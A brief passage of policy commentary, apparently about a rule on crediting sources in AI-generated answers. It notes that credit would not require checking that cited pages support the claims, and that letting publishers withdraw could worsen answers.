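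Proper credit could make errors easier to find, but the rule wouldn't require anyone to check whether the credited page supports the statement. Letting publishers withdraw could even make answers worse if the best sources leave.
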